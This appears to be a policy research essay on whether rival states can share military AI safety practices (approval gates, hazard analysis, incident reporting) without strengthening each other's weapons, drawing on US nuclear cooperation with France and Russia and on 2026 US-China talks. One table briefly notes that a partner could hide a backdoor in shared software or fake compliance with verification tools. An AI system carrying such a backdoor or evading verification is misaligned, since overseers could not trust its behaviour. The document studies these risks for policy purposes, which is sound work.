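In November 1971, Rogers passed on a letter listing safety procedures and systems that the United States and France could discuss (*Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, 1971). The letter ruled out sharing Restricted Data, a legal category that includes warhead designs. The congressional committee on atomic energy held a hearing on the plan, and all but one of its members seem to have been content with it, judging by Eliot's *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger* (1971). President Nixon had also approved limited help with missiles, on the condition that it did not "provide France with a distinct new capability", according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *National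 Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971).

By 1973 French engineers had three designs for the primary, the part of a warhead that sets off the rest, and needed to choose one. American law made it difficult to tell them how to build it, so the two sides discussed "negative guidance", in which the French would present their work and American experts would say only whether they were on the right track. Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, told Henry Kissinger that this was apparently the help France needed most urgently and that would save it the most time and money.

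A few refusals could save the French years of work. Suppose that only one of the three designs works, and that developing and testing each takes two years. If the French try them in random order, they will on average develop one wrong design first. American experts could spare them those two years with at most two answers, without revealing any measurements or materials. Two answers contain far less information than a warhead drawing, but the French could already produce drawings and only needed to know which one to pursue.

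*Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (History News Network, 2011) compares the method to the game of 20 questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, if the person asking knows enough to choose good questions.

It is unclear how much the Americans told the French. The French defence minister promised that there would be "no written trace" of the help. Former officials admitted to the political scientist Richard Ullman that nobody could be sure what American scientists said to French colleagues over lunch and dinner (quoted by the blogger Pete, 2020). The help had some limits. In 1975, American officials told France that they had not authorised help with the design of a booster trigger (*Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze*, 1975, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

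The French analyst Bruno Tertrais concludes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that, as far as is publicly known, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything else it could not have developed alone. Even if that is true, the help may have benefited France greatly by saving it several years.

The official safety programme also expanded in 1975, when Kissinger extended it to underground nuclear tests in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*. The United States wanted France to stop testing in the atmosphere and to contain its underground tests safely. But the memorandum also allowed technical exchanges, including on instrumentation, that would "improve the efficacy" of the French test programme. With better instruments, designers can learn more about how a warhead performed, so the safety cooperation could also help to improve weapons.

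French politicians seem to have cared less about the original programme. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* quotes an American general's handwritten comment from 1974 that they did not consider the work on safety and warhead handling "particularly valuable". A state that doesn't much want safety advice has a reason to press for something more useful, and the state advising it has a reason to agree if it wants good relations.

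This drift was partly deliberate. The Nixon administration thought a stronger French force would help the West against the Soviet Union, so it had no strong reason to keep safety separate from performance. A state helping a rival would guard that boundary more carefully, but it should still be wary of negative guidance, because experts can easily persuade themselves that they are giving nothing away. An American who tells Chinese engineers that one of their three ways of training a detector will fail may save them months of work without describing any American system.

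### Is complexity the best explanation?

Ding's explanation fits all four of his cases.

| Case | Technology | Ties between engineers | Relations with Washington | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple lock | Few | Hostile | Idea shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Built-in lock | Recent and limited | Tense | No locks |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Built-in lock | Very few | Sanctions, then partnership | Outside protection, no locks |
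| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security systems | Strong | Friendly at first | Shared |

The Soviet Union needed no close ties because the lock was simple. Russia, China and Pakistan all wanted more complex help, but only Russia had close ties. Trust matters because engineers can't clear every sentence in advance. When someone asks an unexpected question, they have to judge on the spot how much they can say, and they will say very little to a stranger who may be trying to learn secrets. Ryabev thought the Russian scientists could make these judgments because they were experienced professionals who "knew where the boundaries lay".

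The law only partly explains why some countries got help and others did not. American law restricts the sharing of warhead information with any country, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Officials also found ways to work within it when they wanted to, by leaving Restricted Data out of what they shared with France and by signing a formal agreement with Russia. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helps explain Pakistan's case, because it doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, but it explains China's less well, because it does recognise China as one.

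Political relations explain some of the pattern. The Cox report made contact with Chinese weapons scientists very risky for American politicians, and Russia received help when it was poor and no longer seemed an enemy. But the Soviet Union received the idea of PALs when relations were terrible, and Pakistan did not receive PALs even after it became a partner against terrorism.

Fear of spreading nuclear know-how may explain the four results as well as Ding's theory does. The Soviet Union and Russia already had a huge arsenal and experienced designers, so they had the least to learn from Americans about warheads. China and Pakistan had much more to learn. A cautious government that considered only how much the recipient could gain, and not trust between engineers, might have made the same four decisions.

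France is some evidence against that simple version of the fear, because it was behind the United States and still received help. Its alliance with the United States is the most likely reason, but trust between experts also played a part. In September 1973 the French defence minister said his government would show the Americans all its atomic data as a sign of its "great trust" in John Foster, who had stepped down as the Pentagon's research chief earlier that year.

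Ding's explanation may also have cause and effect partly reversed. Governments may let their weapons engineers meet because they have already decided to help. In the Russian case, Congress was approving help before most of the meetings took place. But the laboratories started their own projects in 1993, before Washington had answered Ilkaev, and those projects helped to bring about the formal agreement. The engineers probably did more than carry out a decision made elsewhere.

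Four cases can't settle what determines whether a country receives help. If a researcher considers ten explanations, each no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a country receives help, the chance that at least one gets all four cases right is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. Ding's argument is stronger than this calculation implies, because the cases include evidence about why people acted as they did. But the United States was the sender in all four cases, and Moscow was the recipient in two.

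Secrecy also limits the evidence. The United States helped France for years before Ullman revealed it in 1989, and the *Times* knew about the programme in Pakistan for three years before publishing (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007). Other cases may still be secret. Even in the known cases, researchers can see whether a state shared something, but not how many accidents the sharing prevented or whether it improved a weapon.

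### Which AI safeguards work like a lock?

American officials and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, have compared sharing AI safety with sharing permissive action links (PALs). The comparison is useful for safeguards that engineers can add to a finished weapon, but misleading for those they have to build into the trained network.

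| AI safeguard | Closest nuclear device | Could a rival build it from a description? | Effect on finding and hitting targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that blocks any attack without a valid approval | Early PAL | Yes | None when approval arrives |
| Check that a munition has flown the planned distance before it arms | Environmental sensing device | Yes | Almost none |
| Monitor that blocks attacks when the camera sees something unfamiliar | Environmental sensing device | Partly, since it needs the network's training pictures | Some hits lost |
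| Protection that stops a thief from removing the software's limits | Later PAL | Only in part | None |
| Training that makes recognition hold up in fog or under camouflage | Safety designed into the warhead | Often, with data and experiments | Improves |

The approval gate described earlier is the closest match to an early PAL, because it works outside the network. A sender could describe the gate in a public lecture, and the rival's engineers could write their own version.

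In one respect, such a gate is easier to share than the PALs that China wanted. Modern methods of signing messages stay secure even when everyone knows how they work, as long as the key is secret, so the sender could explain the whole method without helping anyone forge its approvals. As with PALs, it could say more about preventing accidents than about stopping thieves, because it would still have to keep secret how its weapons resist someone who has captured one and taken it apart.

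An AI version of the environmental sensing device is harder to build. Missile engineers can design the device to detect the conditions of a normal flight because physics predicts them, but no theory defines a normal picture of a road. A monitor has to learn what is normal from the network's training pictures, and it may fail on the same pictures that confuse the network. The sender could share the idea of a monitor, but the rival would have to develop and test one on its own data.

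The figure of 1 in 1,000,000 for two strong links holds only if they fail independently. Suppose a drone's network makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and its monitor misses 1 in 10 of those mistakes because both learned from similar pictures. A dangerous mistake then goes uncaught in 1 of 10,000 encounters, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 rate. A rival that copies the nuclear design without checking for shared weaknesses may trust its drones far too much.

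Robustness training differs most from a lock because it can make a rival's weapons safer and also improve their aim. That risk hardly arose with the early locks. A PAL doesn't make a warhead more accurate or its explosion larger, so the Americans could hope that Soviet missiles would become safer without becoming more destructive.

Ding's theory is less helpful for this kind of safeguard. It explains why complex technology is hard to transfer, but complex AI methods can spread very easily. Anyone can download code for adversarial training, and a rival's engineers can run it without help from American engineers. They may still need tacit knowledge to make the method work on a military sensor, such as which test results to distrust or when more data will not help. If trust between engineers made that knowledge easier to pass on, the knowledge would help the rival hit targets as well as prevent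 accidents.

More complex nuclear safety devices were usually riskier for the sender to share, because they were the ones closest to the warhead. This pattern can fail for AI. Proving that an approval gate has no faults may take great skill, but a sender could teach that skill without improving anyone's targeting. A short training recipe may be easy to pass on and still improve a weapon considerably. A sender that judged AI safeguards by their complexity would therefore sometimes withhold harmless ones and share dangerous ones.

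### Accidents, owners and time

An AI accident is also less obviously everyone's problem than an accidental nuclear explosion. When an interviewer raised this difficulty in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding gave the example of a military drone that enters contested waters because of a fault or a hacker. Both sides would want to avoid that. But most military AI failures will harm the army that owns the system more than its rival, as when a planning aid sends fuel to the wrong depot. A state has little reason to help a rival prevent such failures, and may even welcome them in a war.

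Owners can also undermine their own safeguards. According to the Columbia history, the Pentagon set the secret code at American missile silos to eight zeros, which made the lock almost useless. The owner of an approval gate could weaken it in the same way with a software update, whereas changing a device sealed inside a warhead requires a trip to the weapons plant. Sharing a software lock therefore provides less lasting protection than sharing a nuclear one.

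American and Russian weapons engineers took about three years to build trust, from the visit of November 1991 to the agreement of 1994. Conditions were unusually favourable, because Russia's laboratories needed money and both governments feared that terrorists might get Russian nuclear material. AI may change a great deal in three years, so by the time engineers finished negotiating over one generation of systems, their armies could already have replaced it. RAND concludes that experts need to start talking before their governments need an agreement, and Ding recommends the same.

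The United States and China are not well placed to follow this advice. They jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue on protecting nuclear material, on which the two countries' interests largely coincide. Engineers who train targeting networks would have a harder time finding a similar subject, because much of what they know about preventing mistakes is also knowledge about hitting targets.

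## Can hazard analysis and safety management be shared on their own?

Engineers from rival states may be able to discuss how their armies organise safety work without teaching each other to hit targets. This process-level sharing means explaining how people look for hazards, rate them, review changes and record accidents, without handing over data, technical methods or results from a real weapon. It is close to the nontechnical cooperation that RAND prefers.

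### A hazard analysis of one drone

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems. Many older methods focus on parts that might break. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part worked but someone gave a wrong or mistimed command.

Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes the army wants to avoid. For the tank-hunting drone, they might list two:

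- L1: the drone kills or injures people whom nobody meant to attack
- L2: an unintended attack starts or widens a war

They then list hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough:

- H1: the drone attacks something the operator has not approved
- H2: the operator approves an attack because of wrong or outdated information
- H3: the drone stays armed outside the area or period that the commander authorised

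Next the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The commander sets the area and the period, the operator approves attacks or calls them off, and the drone's computer steers and arms the warhead. For each command, they ask what happens if it is not given, is given wrongly, comes too early or too late, ends too soon, or lasts too long. Each dangerous case is called an unsafe control action and leads to a constraint on the design.

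| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator does not call off an attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target | The drone must show the operator the target area for as long as an abort would still work |
| Someone gives it wrongly | The operator approves an attack on a bus | The operator must have a picture of the vehicle, and time to inspect it, before approving |
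| It comes too late | The operator approves after another vehicle has taken the target's place | The drone must reject an approval based on a picture older than a set limit |
| It lasts too long | The approval stays valid after the drone loses sight of the target | The approval must lapse when the drone loses sight of the target |

The table does not name a sensor, a dataset or a detection threshold, and it leaves even the age limit for pictures blank. A rival's engineers could apply it to their own drone without learning anything about the sender's. The constraints would make the drone hit fewer targets and would not improve its aim.

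In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. An operator might approve an attack on a bus because the radio link delays the picture by four seconds, or because the screen still shows the previous vehicle's label. To find such causes, the analysts need to know the real delay and how the real screen works. A sender could therefore demonstrate the whole method on an invented drone, but should keep the finished analysis of its own drone secret, for the same reasons it should keep an assurance case secret.

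Engineers can also use STPA to improve performance. Leveson and John Thomas's free 2018 handbook lists loss of mission among the losses that analysts may choose. If a rival adds "an enemy tank escapes" to its list, it can use the same questions to discover, for example, that operators often approve an attack only after the tank has reached the trees.

### Rating the hazards

MIL-STD-882 is the Pentagon's standard for system safety, and anyone can download it. In the 2012 edition, engineers assign each hazard a severity and a probability, then look up the risk in a matrix. The percentages below come from an example in the standard's appendix.

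| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

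A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause at least $10 million of damage. Who may accept a risk depends on its rating. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but only the top acquisition official of the armed service can accept a high one.

Suppose a drone flies 20 missions in its life and wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle on 1 mission in 4,000. Its lifetime chance of doing so is about 20/4,000, or 0.5%. The hazard's probability is therefore occasional and its severity is catastrophic, which makes the risk high. If engineers reduce the rate to less than 1 in 20,000 missions, the lifetime chance falls below 0.1% and the risk rating drops from high to serious.

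The standard defines a mishap as unintended death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Unlike the definition that Kapusta and colleagues use, this definition does not cover an enemy tank that escapes unharmed. It does cover damage to the drone itself, so an army that uses the standard to prevent crashes will have more drones left to fight with.

### Four risks in four areas

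*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues) compares areas of cooperation and considers four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI, including its dangerous abilities. It could help the rival more than the sender and so narrow the sender's lead. It could expose secrets, as when research on AI cyberattacks requires details of a country's own networks. It could also let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

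They consider these risks for verification (ways of checking claims about AI systems), protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software) and evaluation (ways of testing models).

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Enabling harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely when it only confirms known facts | Unlikely for the same reason | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
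| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal if both sides have that knowledge | Low unless the protocols are very detailed | No direct route, but states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though much already exists | Possible, but easier to detect on a shared system | Depends on links to national systems | Misuse of computers, or hidden backdoors |
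| Evaluation | Mostly indirect, as developers chase scores | Possible through methods that draw out a model's best performance | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Joint tests may give a partner access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, but they do not advise against the other two. Their example of a risky evaluation method is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. Testers use such methods to measure a model's best performance, and developers can build them into their products.

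These judgments rest on argument rather than experiments, and they leave out the benefits of cooperating in each area. The table also supports cooperation on protocols more strongly than cooperation on verification, which could expose secrets and let a partner cheat. To make cheating harder, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

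Another advantage of protocols is that states can agree on them and then apply them separately. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which states work on something together, from coordination, in which they pursue a common goal separately. Two armies could agree that every drone needs a hazard analysis, and each could then do its own analyses without meeting again.

### When the system is a weapon

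Bucknall and colleagues study AI safety research in general, and some of their reasoning applies differently to armed systems. They consider protocols safe to share largely because both sides already know what goes into them. But they warn that detailed best practices on national security could expose secrets, and suggest sticking to less sensitive topics. Much of the work on an armed drone would be too sensitive by that standard. For example, the rule "reject approvals based on old pictures" is general enough to share, but from "reject pictures older than four seconds" an enemy would learn how quickly it has to swap one vehicle for another.

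The danger of advancing the frontier nearly disappears, because a hazard analysis of a drone won't improve the world's best AI models. The danger of helping a rival grows, because the two sides' weapons may fight each other. The four risks don't include making the rival's weapons harder to jam or deceive, perhaps because civilian AI laboratories don't normally do this to each other's models, but a sender has to consider it too.

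States could also use safety standards to gain a military advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese actors who pushed telecommunications standards through an international body and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse exceptional. Similarly, a state with excellent jammers might propose that every military drone turn away when it loses its radio link. This would be a sensible safety rule, but it would also let that state drive off its rivals' drones by jamming them.

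Verification also becomes harder, because inspectors would have to examine munitions instead of data centres. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the other could see. An inspection of a munition would need a similar limit, such as a device that confirms which program controls the fuze and reveals nothing else. The United States and Russia, the two main rivals in Open Skies, have both left the treaty despite its limits on sensors.

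### What experts can discuss unofficially

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, reach a similar conclusion about unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. They look for topics that are unlikely to spread knowledge of how to build dangerous AI or reveal how advanced a country's AI is. Their list includes lessons from assessing risks before release, hiring outside auditors and organising teams to attack a model. It also includes national regulation and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

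Guest and Williams add that such discussions are low-risk only if participants can avoid non-public technical details, which is hard for people who work on weapons. Some participants might also reveal secrets deliberately to build trust. The brief does not cover the danger that spies will target participants, or how to weigh secrecy against fewer accidents.

Some items on a list for civilian AI don't suit weapons. Guest and Williams include anomaly detection, which means recognising when an AI system is behaving in a potentially hazardous way. A drone's monitor for unfamiliar images could use a related method, but an army could use the same method to search a landscape for objects that don't belong there, such as a missile launcher under a net.

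The 22 testing practices that CNAS published in 2024 show that experts from rival countries can agree on this kind of material even when the subject is military. They are weaker evidence that armies will follow the practices, because the experts could not make commitments for their governments.

### Would a rival gain too much, or too little?

A lagging army may have good drones but no habit of reporting mistakes or reviewing changes. Better organisation would then make its drones more effective as well as safer. Suppose the army issues 12 software updates a year, and four contain a serious fault. One makes the drones attack more civilian vehicles, and three make them miss more tanks. Over two years, an outside reviewer who catches half of all faults would stop, on average, one update that endangers civilians and three that weaken the weapon.

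The sender could recommend a narrower review that checks only for unintended harm. The rival could easily widen it, although reviewers would then need more time and tests.

But documents alone will not create such a review. The reviewer needs the authority to stop an update that a general wants, and engineers must be able to report mistakes without ruining their careers. A foreign government can't supply either. Reviewers also rely on tacit knowledge, such as when to distrust a reassuring answer. These dependencies make process knowledge less dangerous to share, but also make sharing it less likely to prevent accidents.

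A rival might also adopt the paperwork without the evidence that should support it. To rate the drone's risk as serious instead of high, the army has to show that it wrongly attacks civilian vehicles in fewer than 1 in 20,000 missions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 representative missions without any such attack. An army that has run only 500 might record the probability as "remote" anyway, because someone less senior can approve a lower risk. The form could then lead its commanders to trust the drone more than they did before.

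Pentagon engineers have a partial answer because ordinary software rarely has a reliable failure probability either. Under MIL-STD-882, they rate software by how much control it has and how severe an accident could be. If it could cause a catastrophe and acts with little or no human control, they must analyse its requirements, design and code and test it in depth. This works for the program that handles the drone's approvals, but it works badly for the recognition network, which has no such code to inspect.

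The constraints from the hazard analysis are more useful to an army with little data. An approval to attack that lapses when the drone loses sight of its target prevents some wrongful attacks, even if nobody knows how often the network makes mistakes. A safety process can therefore reduce accidents without data or advanced methods if it produces rules that engineers can enforce outside the network.

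Much of this material is already public, so sending a rival another copy of MIL-STD-882 would achieve nothing. What the two sides can't download is practice in working together. Suppose an American team and a Chinese team separately analyse the same invented drone. The Americans find 20 hazards, the Chinese find 24, and 12 are on both lists, so together they have found 32. The Chinese team found 12 of the 20 American hazards, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all hazards, there are about

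24 / 0.6 = 40

hazards in total, and both teams missed about 8. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams learned from the same handbook and overlook the same things.

Neither team has to describe a real weapon in this exercise, though a very specific hazard might suggest that one army has already had that accident. The teams would also learn whether they mean the same thing by words such as "autonomous" and "abort", which officers would need to know before using those words in a crisis.

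### What an incident report could contain

Accident reports could also use a shared format. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. A common definition of an incident would make different countries' records easier to compare. States would also have to agree on which incidents to report, whom to report them to, and what information to include.

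For a drone that strays across a border, an urgent report could be very short:

- when and where the incident happened, and what kind of system was involved
- whether its owner intended the action
- whether the system is still active, and what the owner is doing to stop it
- what the owner wants the other side to do

The report does not have to explain the cause, which the owner may not know for weeks, because the other side can decide not to retaliate without knowing what went wrong. A later report on the cause might help both armies prevent a repeat, but it would be a failure finding, with all the dangers of revealing a weakness. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, which they could do without describing the weapon.

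The two sides also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it. If the threshold is too low, officers will ignore the messages, and if it is too high, the first message may arrive after fighting has started. Armies that use similar severity categories could agree to report any potentially catastrophic incident involving the other side's forces or territory.

A state could still lie and call a deliberate incursion an accident. To make this harder, the drone's owner could immediately send a cryptographic hash of the drone's log. This is a short code calculated from the log that does not reveal its contents. If the dispute continued, the owner could show the log to a neutral expert, who would recalculate the code. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log since the owner sent the code, though the owner could have falsified it before then.

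### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China developed their September 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel around the time of their leaders' summit in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments then confirmed the dialogue and the channel in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

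The quoted passages do not define an incident, so it isn't clear whether a stray military drone would count. It might instead fall under a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported. Either arrangement could work without the two sides sharing any assurance knowledge, since they can warn each other that something has gone wrong without explaining how they test for it. They would share some if they agreed on a reporting format or later exchanged findings about causes.

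Economic officials have been prominent in these talks. China's commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly described what the talks should cover. The prominence of economic officials may make it easier to discuss commercial AI models than weapons.

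Bessent has also made the proposal that most clearly involves assurance knowledge. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If officials discuss who should run the tests and who can delay a release, they will be sharing process, but discussing how to draw out a model's strongest abilities would share evaluation methods that could help a rival's developers. Bessent was referring to advanced models in general, so the exchange might not cover a drone's detector.

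Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that attacks a single tank on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second. A commander who launches 50 drones and lets them choose their targets might also satisfy the second rule.

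The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the report does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. So far, the understanding is a promise about how to use AI and contains no assurance knowledge. The two sides would begin to share such knowledge if they explained how they check that an operator has time to decide, or that a drone waits for approval.

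The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a 23 November discussion of how the two countries were taking the dialogue forward. It is unclear whether officials held that round or have exchanged any testing practices.

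## Is unreliability what holds a lagging military back?

Whether an exchange of testing practices would let China field more weapons depends on what limits the number it fields now. Better testing could bring finished drones into service if commanders are leaving them in storage because they distrust the software, but it could not make up for a shortage of chips at the factories.

### The shortage that matters

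A binding constraint is the one shortage whose relief would increase output while relief of the others would not. Suppose an army has chips for 1,000 AI-guided drones and crews for 800, but its commanders have approved the software for only 200. It fields the smallest of the three numbers:

drones fielded = min(chips, crews, approvals) = min(1,000, 800, 200) = 200

More chips or crews would not let the army field more drones. If a foreign state's testing methods persuaded the commanders to approve every drone, the army would field 800, and the number of crews would become the new limit. If the army had chips for only 150 drones, the same methods would not increase the number it fields.

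Suppose also that 1 drone in 100 causes an accident each month, and that the shared methods halve this rate.

| Situation before sharing | Drones fielded, before and after | Accidents a month, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders refuse untested software | 200 → 800 | 2 → 4 |
| Commanders field the software untested | 800 → 800 | 8 → 4 |
| Chips are short | 150 → 150 | 1.5 → 0.75 |

If an army's commanders refuse untested software, sharing assurance knowledge with it adds 600 armed drones, and accidents double even though each drone is safer. An army that fields its drones untested gains no extra drones and has four fewer accidents a month, which makes it the best candidate for help. Its drones may still hit more targets, though, because reliability makes them more effective. If a shortage of chips limits an army, sharing changes little for now, but the army keeps the knowledge and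 can use it when more chips arrive.

### What Chinese defence writers complain about

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote 20 of the articles, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

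Many of these writers distrust current AI. They worry that nobody can explain or predict what it will do, that false alarms could start a war, and that weapons could hit civilians or friendly troops. Soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all, so distrust could keep weapons out of service. But the articles also describe problems that better testing would not solve.

| Obstacle | What the writers report | Could shared assurance methods help? |
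|---|---|---|
| Trust | Operators can't explain or predict the AI's behaviour | Yes, if tests show that the system works |
| Testing | Trials are expensive and common standards are missing | Partly, since methods don't pay for trials |
| Data | Some records exist only on paper, and China has not fought a war in over four decades | Very little |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors lag behind the best foreign ones and struggle to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters | No |
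| Networks | Radio links are too slow for drones' video, and jamming disrupts them | No |

Some of these obstacles cause others. If a drone's camera can't tell a warship from a ferry, commanders are right to distrust the drone, and a good test would only confirm their opinion.

The articles show that some Chinese experts have these worries, but not how common or accurate the worries are. Bresnick chose the 59 articles from a set of 130 because they discussed obstacles. Authors outside the PLA may know little about its newest systems, and those inside may not be free to describe them. Censorship may also have removed the harshest criticism.

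Bresnick treats recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can harm a writer's career. That is reasonable, but a call for a new test site might also come from an institute that wants money to build one. The study leaves out staffing and operational concepts, which some of the articles also raise. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick adds that China depends on foreign chips, that the PLA may lack skilled staff, and that centralised decision-making may limit its use of AI.

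### What the PLA buys and shows

Purchases are better evidence of what an army wants than articles are. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the PLA as experimenting with what is available instead of waiting for breakthroughs.

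The PLA is ordering so much unproven AI so quickly that it must be willing to try it. But it could still be cautious about fielding these systems, since buying a prototype is one way to find out whether it works. The requests don't show which products worked or which ones units adopted.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 with a stated value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Awards between May and December rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The contracts cover test and evaluation technology as well as drones and language models, so the PLA already buys some of its assurance tools at home. The paper covers only public contracts, and secret ones may look quite different.

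American officials can draw on secret intelligence, and the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that in 2024 the PLA was still experimenting with AI and developing the theory and doctrine for using it in war. More than unreliability was therefore holding the PLA back. China also trailed the West in the most advanced graphics chips. But the Pentagon judges that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, and that deadline could make commanders less patient about testing.

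More recent reports suggest that China is moving towards wider use. Semafor reported that in August 2026 China unveiled an AI system that helps commanders choose targets and allocate resources for mass air strikes. In September CETC, a state-owned electronics company, wrote that drone swarms were moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). CETC is one of the PLA's largest AI suppliers and Liang's newspaper is state-run, so both have reason to make progress sound fast.

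The chain of command may limit a lagging military more than its software does. Writers in the PLA's own newspaper argue that drone warfare moves too fast for the chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. If an officer has to ask a superior before every attack, a drone that can recognise a target in a second will often have to wait for permission, however thoroughly the army has tested it.

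Distrust of officers could also make China adopt some kinds of AI sooner. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision aids partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. Its leaders might then accept an unproven planning aid while refusing to let an equally unproven drone choose targets. BusinessWorld notes that Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control.

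None of this evidence includes a case in which commanders refused to field a finished Chinese system because it hadn't been tested well enough. Distrust is probably one of several limits, and the main one may differ from system to system. A sender's intelligence agencies could look for more direct signs of distrust, such as drones kept in storage although trained crews are available, or software that units receive and then switch off. Production lines running well below capacity would instead suggest a shortage of chips.

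### Russia and Ukraine test at the front

In autumn 2023, Russia and Ukraine boasted of small drones that could recognise a target and home in on it. More than four months later, these drones had made no measurable difference, according to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*. The journalist David Hambling noticed that new videos from Russia's Lancet drone no longer showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three drone experts thought he was probably right, though nobody could confirm it from the videos alone.

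If Hambling was right, unreliability did delay Russia. But the software didn't work well enough, which is a different problem from lacking proof that good software works. Earlier tests might have spared Russia an embarrassing release, but its engineers would still have had to build a better system.

Cost and size may also explain the delay. Volunteers were assembling many of the drones on kitchen tables. A Lancet carries only about 3 kilograms of explosive, so it has little room for a powerful computer. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS pointed out that both armies preferred to buy large numbers of cheap drones and count on some getting through.

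By March 2025 some AI guidance was working well. Breaking Defense (2025), citing a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, reported that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Jamming accounts for much of the difference because it cuts the radio link a pilot needs, while a drone that guides itself can continue to its target without that link.

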